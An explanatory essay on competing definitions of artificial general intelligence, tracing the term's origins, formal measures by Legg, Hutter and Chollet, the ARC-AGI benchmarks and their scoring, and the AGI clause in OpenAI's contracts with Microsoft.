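# Competing definitions of artificial general intelligence and the problem of uneven capabilities

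## Where the term came from and what it meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Nobody has settled what "as broad" means, and people use the term for quite different machines. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer revised in July 2026, Bergmann and Downie (2024) still call AGI hypothetical and report that researchers don't agree on what would qualify. Other people think AGI already exists. The disagreement is partly about what today's systems can do, but much of it is about what the term means.

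### Narrow and general

"General" makes sense here only in contrast to "narrow". A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play checkers. A newer one is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Bergmann and Downie rate it above every human scientist at that task. Narrow systems can therefore be extremely good at what they do, but they lack range. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who helped name AGI, went further in a 2024 Intel podcast with Camille Morhardt, saying that the intelligence in Deep Blue belonged to the engineers who worked out how to make a computer play chess.

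The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines. *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a later collection, recounts how early disappointments made mainstream researchers wary of ambitious projects, so they turned to problems in single domains. Some researchers thought this made the field more rigorous. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, thought it had led the field away from its original subject, and complained that few researchers still worked on general intelligence directly.

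The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) gives a different account. He says that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI for its first sixty years, and that they fell short because it is very hard to achieve. Both accounts may be right. Ben Goertzel later said he learned at the first AGI workshop, in 2006, how many researchers privately held such ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations.

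### A paper about war

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of is in a paper that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) worried about arms races. His main concern was the "assembler", a hypothetical molecular machine that could copy itself and then manufacture almost anything, including weapons. A country with assemblers might multiply its arsenal within days. If two rivals were roughly equal, the one that started a single copying cycle late would face about twice as many weapons as it had, so each would have reason to build first and perhaps to strike first.

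Gubrud saw AI as another source of the same danger. He reasoned that people, more than materials or technology, limit how much a country can produce and how hard it can fight, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. Machines that could replace them would remove that limit even if assemblers never worked.

His definition follows from that worry. He described systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples were running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems would not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, and they could lack any ability their work did not require.

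So Gubrud defined AGI by the jobs a machine could do. A machine that could do all the work of a general staff but could not understand jokes would have met his definition, as long as the work didn't require understanding them. He also expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence, which is close to what later writers described as uneven capabilities.

### The second coinage

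About five years later, another group came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and could not find a title. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is also real in its own way, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much love the term, but no one suggested a better one.

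Voss remembers deciding on the term jointly with Goertzel and Legg, also in 2002, while The Atlas Society's biography *Peter Voss* dates the term to 2001. Goertzel's account is more detailed, and he credits someone else, which is a reason to believe him about who coined the term. The three may well still have discussed the title together.

Some dates in these recollections conflict with other sources. Goertzel and Voss both say that the book came out in 2005, but the bibliographic record for *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) dates it to 2007 and lists Voss as the author of one chapter. Goertzel's post also says that he met Gubrud at the second AGI conference "in 2010". He corrects the year to 2009 in a later interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013). The corrected date fits an annual series that began in Memphis in 2008.

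In that interview, Goertzel also says he wanted the label to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects, and to encourage more work on general intelligence by anybody. He kept the conferences open to every technical approach. A loose term suited this purpose because researchers who agreed on little else could adopt it. By 2011, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter history of the term, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were calling AGI the emerging term of art for "real" AI.

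The 2007 book did try to give the term some content. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote its opening chapter, and they describe software that can solve complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself autonomously, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". They then list five abilities that such a system should have:

- solving general problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense that a human can;
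- most probably, solving problems in some particular domains with special efficiency;
- using its general and its specialised abilities together;
- learning from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
- getting better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them.

Two of the five criteria concern learning. The authors don't count the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, because it learned nothing, although it solved some puzzles. Gubrud had also mentioned acquiring knowledge, but he cared about whether a machine could take over the work.

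Despite their title, Pennachin and Goertzel had doubts about the word "general", conceding that human intelligence is "not all that general". Much of it is specialised for seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is framed as a familiar social situation. Goertzel repeated the point in 2011, arguing that generality is a matter of degree because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

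### Strong AI and superintelligence

Goertzel passed over the older phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude about programs like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else. John Searle had given that name to the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and he argued in 1980 that it is false. He imagined an English speaker locked in a room with books of Chinese symbols and English instructions for manipulating them. The person could follow the instructions to send out replies that pass for a Chinese speaker's without understanding any Chinese.

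The argument concerns whether a machine understands, not how good its replies are. Someone who accepts it can still believe that AGI is possible, because a machine might do everything a human worker does without having a mind. Gubrud said as much when he set consciousness aside. Pennachin and Goertzel blurred the distinction between having a mind and being capable by including feelings in their description, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean roughly what Goertzel meant by AGI.

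Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Bergmann and Downie point out that a system as capable as an average person could count as AGI but would be nowhere near superintelligence. Some writers still use the terms interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University website, refers to "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" and gives "strong AI" as another synonym.

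Gubrud's paper offers some excuse for this. He thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a machine with merely human reasoning could still work without rest, calculate quickly and be copied without each copy needing twenty years of schooling. That is a prediction about what would follow from AGI, so it does not make the two words mean the same thing.

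### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which humans to compare the system with, which tasks count, how many of them it must pass, and whether it must show performance, learning or autonomy. Many definitions leave some of these choices unstated. Bergmann and Downie begin by describing AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task", and later, discussing a similar definition, they ask which tasks and which people should count.

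The choice of people matters because a score means little on its own. Researchers compare it with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group. A system that answers 70% of the questions in a medical examination correctly may do far better than passers-by would but worse than practising doctors would, and both comparisons are valid. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, requires expert-level performance, while Bergmann and Downie require only the performance of an ordinary person.

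In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) asks what "everything" could mean if AGI is a system that can do everything. He has written a book on AGI and concludes that nobody can define it. Most people who offer a definition avoid "everything" by limiting the definition to certain kinds of activity. Gubrud focused on industry and war, and METR focuses on non-physical work. To test a system, researchers then need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the choice of benchmark largely determines which tasks count.

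Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the pass mark alone. If the system must pass in every area that counts, the result depends on the level of its weakest ability, which is its capability floor. If an average is enough, a very high score in mathematics can make up for a very low one elsewhere. METR requires "the vast majority" of non-physical work, which allows some failures but doesn't specify which ones.

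Performance, learning and autonomy are easy to confuse because competent people usually have all three, but an AI system could learn without being autonomous, or be autonomous without learning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI systems that act for a user, distinguishes between the two. Learning and adaptation cover a system's ability to improve its performance and change its behaviour, and autonomy is its capacity to operate without external guidance.

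Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, illustrate the difference between performance and learning. Developers train a neural network on very large amounts of text, and often on images and sound, largely by having it predict what comes next. The finished model produces text, and developers can give it tools. Voss objects that this model is "read-only". It can consult an outside database or use earlier parts of a conversation, but the model itself does not change. He wants what researchers call continual learning, which means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skills from experience after training has ended. Voss sells a rival technology, so his forecast that language models will never achieve this calls for some caution, but the distinction between performance and learning is valid without it.

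Here is how five of these descriptions settle the four questions:

| Description | Which humans | Which tasks | How many | What the system must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | "The human brain"; no group named | Industrial and military operations | Essentially any phase | Mainly performance |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Humans in general | Problems in a variety of domains | No number given | Learning and autonomy |
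| Voss, to Morhardt | Humans in general | Skills that humans can learn | Pretty much any | Learning, largely by itself |
| Bergmann and Downie | Humans in general; an average person would do | Cognitive tasks | Any task | Mainly performance |
| METR | Experts | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | The vast majority | Performance good enough to automate the work |

Twenty years ago, the differences between these definitions hardly mattered. A person who does an expert's job has learned it, can usually learn another, and does not need constant supervision. It was natural to expect that a machine that met one definition would meet the others at about the same time.

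Jaggedness, meaning unevenness in a system's abilities relative to the human pattern, undermines that expectation. A jagged system beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy. Current models can discuss a wide range of subjects and work with text, images and speech, but by Bergmann and Downie's account they cannot also learn to drive a car, as most adults can. Definitions that once seemed equivalent therefore give different results for such models, and the same model can come close to AGI on a list of written tasks while failing Voss's test outright.

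## François Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence", later tried to express general intelligence as a formula. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a fly or a chess program. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disagreed in 2019. He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns, and he built a test called ARC to go with his definition.

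### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that takes in information and acts on it, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a world or game that responds to the agent's actions and pays out rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
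- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The score is therefore a weighted sum of the agent's results in every possible environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits and gives 58. An intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations too, so the measure gives simple environments more weight.

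Suppose there were only two environments. The first is a game that rewards the agent whenever its move differs from its previous one. If the shortest description of this game takes 3 bits, its weight is 1/8. The second is chess, which would have a weight of 1/1,024 if its shortest description took 10 bits, though a real description would be much longer. Deep Blue gets the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the other game, so its score is about 0.001. A simple program that stores its last few moves and the rewards they got might average 0.8 in the first game and get nothing at chess, for a score of 0.1, about a hundred times Deep Blue's. Legg and Hutter also rank a very basic learning program above Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

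The result depends heavily on the weights. With equal weights, Deep Blue would win by 1 to 0.8. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because that requires knowing each environment's complexity, which means finding the shortest program that describes it and ruling out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs never stop running, and there is no general method for identifying them. Legg and Hutter suggest substitutes that count a program's running time as well as its length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) address the problem of building a practical test, which they admit is not straightforward.

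### Chollet's objection

Legg and Hutter judge intelligence only by results, and they say that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that developers can "buy" skill by building the necessary knowledge into a system or training it on as much data as it takes. He describes a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move, and plays the move stored for the situation nearest to the current one. With enough data, the program could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle situations unlike those it had stored.

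Skill is a better guide to intelligence in people than in machines, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it. Like Voss, Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the people who built it. He firmly favors defining intelligence by learning rather than performance.

He also rejects Legg and Hutter's ambition to measure everything on one absolute scale. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, he regards human intelligence as specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but they do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that a system is general only within some range of tasks, and that researchers should use the human range because it is the only one they can meaningfully assess.

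His own formula is long, but he gives a schematic version of what each task contributes:

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution, from 0 to 1, that the system cannot get from its starting knowledge or from doing well during practice. Prior knowledge is the share that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising, and it can exceed 1 because a slow learner needs the same information several times. The full formula also weights tasks by how much people value them and averages over all tasks in the chosen range.

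Here is a comparison with made-up numbers for one task. The third row is a program whose developers built in nearly the whole solution.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Preprogrammed expert | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |

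A test of skill would rank the expert first and the two learners equal, whereas Chollet's ratio scores the fast learner four times as high as the slow one and gives the expert no credit.

Chollet's formula has the same practical defect as Legg and Hutter's. It measures difficulty, knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate exactly. His definition may also cover only one aspect of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet himself says that other definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful.

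### Two sets of grid puzzles

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three solved examples, each pairing an input grid with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, choosing the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and then rebounds. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often.

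Chollet allowed three attempts at each answer and gave no partial credit. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. He wanted people and machines to start with roughly the same relevant knowledge, so the puzzles use no words or cultural symbols and rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions that people seem to be born with. Core Knowledge includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as small numbers and basic geometry.

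The first human baseline came from only three people, all with high IQs. For each puzzle, at least one of them found the solution. This showed that the puzzles were solvable, but not how well an ordinary person would do.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the third version, ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined more rules and steps in each puzzle. The Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version.

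### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, how the world works and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols.

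The Foundation gathered a much better baseline this time. It recruited 486 members of the public, tested them at a centre in San Francisco, and paid them a fee plus 5 dollars for each game they solved. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and most attempts lasted less than ten minutes. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it.

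The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten people solved each game. For many games, six or more did. A typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

To score an AI system, the Foundation compares the number of actions it takes on each level with the number a human took. The human figure is the median among the players who completed that level, for example the third-best of five. People who gave up do not count, so the baseline represents a fairly competent player. The Foundation then squares the ratio:

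$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If the human needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, the system gets 25% for the level. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. Systems that beat the human get a limited bonus. In a game with five levels, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that clears the first three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it uses twice as many actions as the human on those three levels, it scores 10%.

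The Foundation also stops a run when the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level, and a system that finishes just within that limit scores 4% on the level. A very low total can therefore come from failing most levels or from solving some of them slowly, so a score of 1% does not mean that the system solved 1% of the games.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The Foundation uses 55 private games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its competition. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that writes programs to model unknown environments, reports results on all 25 public games because the others are not available for general academic use. The Foundation won't put results on the public games on its official leaderboard. These games are easier, and anyone who has seen them can prepare a system for them.

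### How the scores rose

Progress on the first version was slow for years and then very fast. The table gives the main results.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best result reported from the Foundation's competition | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, competition winner | 24% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% on both |
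| August 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 preview | StochasticGoose | 12.58% |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |

The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. The 2024 figure comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, while the Foundation's paper gives 53.5%. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from letting a system adjust itself during the test. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, brought the same kind of progress to language models.

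The preview of ARC-AGI-3 used only three hidden games, so its winning score is not comparable with later ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and used this to guide its exploration. Language models did far worse when the full test came out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players. The Foundation's April revision of its paper uses the easier median baseline and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The new scoring probably explains at least some of the difference between the two results.

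The record score then rose quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He guessed in July that models would saturate the test by the end of the year, and later that month Claude Opus 5 roughly quadrupled the record.

Some of this depends on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material when the conversation grew long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one public game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

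The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new total of 38.3%, compared with 7.8% on the official harness. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so the two totals may not cover the same games.

Chollet responded that settings available to every customer are acceptable, but a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not. This seems to me a correct reading of his definition, because memory is part of learning, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly.

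### What a high score shows about learning

Chollet kept test puzzles secret so that developers could not raise their scores by training on them, but this did not protect ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 permanently. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC, yet in its reasoning it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses for those numbers.

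A much smaller system has the same problem. Cognizant's own account, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), describes a model with 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is tiny by current standards. Cognizant trained it only on ARC data, in about four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. The model scored well on the first test even though it can't learn every skill a human can.

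In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report scoring 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. They take this as evidence that symbolic reasoning can produce some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The result could equally mean that some of the puzzles require less intelligence than Chollet hoped. Chollet acknowledged this possibility in 2019, when he called his claims for ARC highly speculative and said that unintelligent shortcuts might defeat them.

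ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because the private games differ a lot from the public ones. The Foundation's early experiments with harnesses support this. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The human strategy in the harness helped only where it suited the game. Still, a company could train a model on large numbers of games that resemble ARC's. The Foundation says it will discount such gains "to the extent possible", but it doesn't guarantee that it can discount them all.

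A bigger problem is that the benchmark measures only part of Chollet's ratio. It counts the actions a system takes in a new game but not what the system learned in training, which belongs in the denominator as prior knowledge if it is relevant to the game. Chollet wrote in 2019 that researchers should not use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Language models have read far more than any person, so a strict reading of this rule would exclude them.

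The best reply is that only relevant knowledge matters. Chollet's measure barely penalises a system for knowing French history when it is playing an unfamiliar game. If the games are new, the comparison between people and models is fairer than it looks, since people also bring years of experience with objects and video games. But this reply depends on how new the games are to a particular model, and outsiders cannot easily check what a company trained it on.

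*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the efficiency measure also excludes internal computation, so a system can consider many moves before making one. Chollet's 2019 paper lists computing, time, energy and risk as other resources that one might count. The Foundation chose actions because they allow a simple comparison with people, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows cost separately. A system could therefore use fewer actions than a human but cost much more.

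I think a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a few moves. That is a real kind of learning, and the models of early 2026 could hardly do it under the official conditions. The score is weaker evidence of how efficiently the system learns overall, because nobody has measured how much its training contributed.

The Foundation's paper also uses this distinction to explain jaggedness. It argues that reasoning models do well where their training covered the subject and a computer can check the answers, as in programming. It claims that people's ability to reason does not depend on subject knowledge in this way. On that view, a model's abilities are uneven because developers trained them one field at a time. This explanation fits the weak early scores on ARC-AGI-3. It fits the later scores only if the companies trained on similar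 games or the models have begun to reason well outside familiar subjects, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### Closed games and the next test

The Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that could not acquire even one of those skills would fall short of this definition, whereas the benchmark score is an average over a few dozen games.

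The ARC-AGI-3 games leave out most of what people learn. They exclude language and culture by design, and a person can finish one in about 20 minutes. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is always a way to win. By contrast, someone learning a trade often has vague goals, has to deal with other people's reactions, may not discover a mistake until months later, and has to retain the skill. The benchmark does not test whether a system could still play a game a week after learning it, so a model without continual learning can do very well.

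None of this would matter much if success at the games predicted success elsewhere. Chollet said in 2019 that he had not established this for ARC and that doing so would require large studies of people. The Foundation has more recently argued that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, before they became useful for programming. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the Foundation is evaluating its own test.

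The ARC Prize Foundation says a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency, on average, in private games it has never seen. The Foundation accepts that GPT-6 Astra has done this, and admits that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. But it does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

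The definition has stayed the same across versions of ARC, although the new tests can look like moving the goalposts. Each version samples tasks that people still do better than machines, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If that is the method, testing would naturally end when nobody can devise another such test. The drawback is that no score can establish AGI, because someone may later think of another test.

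ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. Both would be useful to measure, but most people cannot produce an important invention on request, let alone improve an AI model, so a test of either might no longer be easy for humans. A system could then fail the test even if it could learn everything an ordinary person can.

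## The OpenAI charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. A system whose skills were all programmed in by its developers scores close to zero under Chollet's formula, but it could meet OpenAI's definition if it had enough of those skills.

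The following year, OpenAI put nearly the same words into a contract with Microsoft. Large sums of money then depended on a phrase that had not been written for a court to interpret.

### What the wording leaves open

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs someone to guide every step, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much help a system may receive. A lawyer who repeatedly asks a model for contract clauses and corrects them is still directing the work. If the lawyer only reads and signs the finished contract, the model is far more autonomous, though it still has a supervisor. Most employees also have supervisors, so the phrase can hardly mean complete independence.

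It is unclear whether "outperform humans" means outperforming an average worker or an expert. Taken literally, the phrase also excludes a system that is exactly as good as people at every job. Paraphrases tend to relax this requirement. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's definition as covering a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which includes systems that only match humans and leaves out physical work.

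OpenAI's definition doesn't mention cost either. Suppose a system writes better audit reports than an accountant, but each report costs $20,000 in computing, while the accountant charges $2,000. The system outperforms the accountant on quality, but no client would use it. If cost counts, the same system could fail the definition one year and meet it the next because computing had become cheaper.

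"Most" depends on what one is counting. In an economy of 60 carers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 accountants who earn $80,000, the accountants make up 40% of the workers and earn 64% of the wages. A system that beats the accountants at everything they do, but can't look after anyone, would meet the definition if "most" refers to pay but not if it refers to people. In either case, the definition sets no minimum capability for the remaining work, so a system with very uneven capabilities could qualify.

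"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, which METR leaves out of its definition. This may decide whether a language model can qualify at all. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. These jobs roughly represent the work a system without a body could take over, and they account for less than half of both jobs and wages. The system could reach a majority by also doing desk work from other jobs, but otherwise it would need robots.

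OpenAI hasn't always used this wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a web page from the company's capped-profit years, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could be smarter than most people and still be a poor employee, for instance because it forgot each day's work overnight.

### The AGI clause

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it and would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI planned to pay for its research by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) asked how this fitted the company's anti-corporate founding philosophy. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that the company could choose whether to license each technology, and that the income would pay for building AGI.

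The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the Techyes news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

That is the charter's definition with "systems" changed to "a system". Fifty narrow programs, each better than people at a different kind of work, might together satisfy the charter. The contract seems to require one system that does most of the work, which is closer to what "general" originally meant. Nobody tested the difference in practice, but lawyers would probably have argued about it if someone had.

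OpenAI's board had the authority to decide whether the company had reached AGI. According to an OpenAI statement preserved in a repost by Cryptonewz, an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP, or intellectual property, here means the models and the methods for making them. Under this wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models but had no claim to the AGI system.

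Other accounts describe the clause as more drastic. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that Microsoft's existing licences would end once the board declared AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, likewise says Microsoft's commercial rights would become void. The narrower reading has better support. The CMA, the British competition regulator, examined the partnership and described an exclusive licence that excluded certain AGI-related property.

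OpenAI had a financial reason to declare that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute that. Every phrase in the definition is open to dispute, and only one of the two companies had the right to interpret it.

### The reported $100 billion test

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made the test more concrete. Neither company had published the agreement. The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of the report.

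At the time, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and profits above the cap belonged to its nonprofit parent. The Information reported that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That total was about $100 billion.

The report suggests that the companies kept the charter's definition and added a profit target, though many people thought the target had replaced it. "Only when" makes the profits a necessary condition, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes them as an addition to a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. If this is right, OpenAI had to meet both conditions, and a hugely profitable chatbot that could do only a few jobs would not have been enough.

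The condition makes sense as a commercial safeguard. Accountants can measure profit, and Microsoft would not lose its rights before OpenAI had systems capable of generating enough profit to pay the early investors in full. But the report refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have tried to declare AGI based on a forecast.

Profit is a poor measure of how capable a system is. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, largely by selling advertising. A narrow AI product that chose advertisements slightly better could earn billions without being able to do anyone's job. A system that could do most human work might earn its maker very little if competitors sold equally good ones, or if the maker gave it away. OpenAI was losing money when The Information published its report and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the condition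 could have delayed a declaration of AGI for years, however capable its systems were.

### An expert panel, then fixed dates

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27%. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025).

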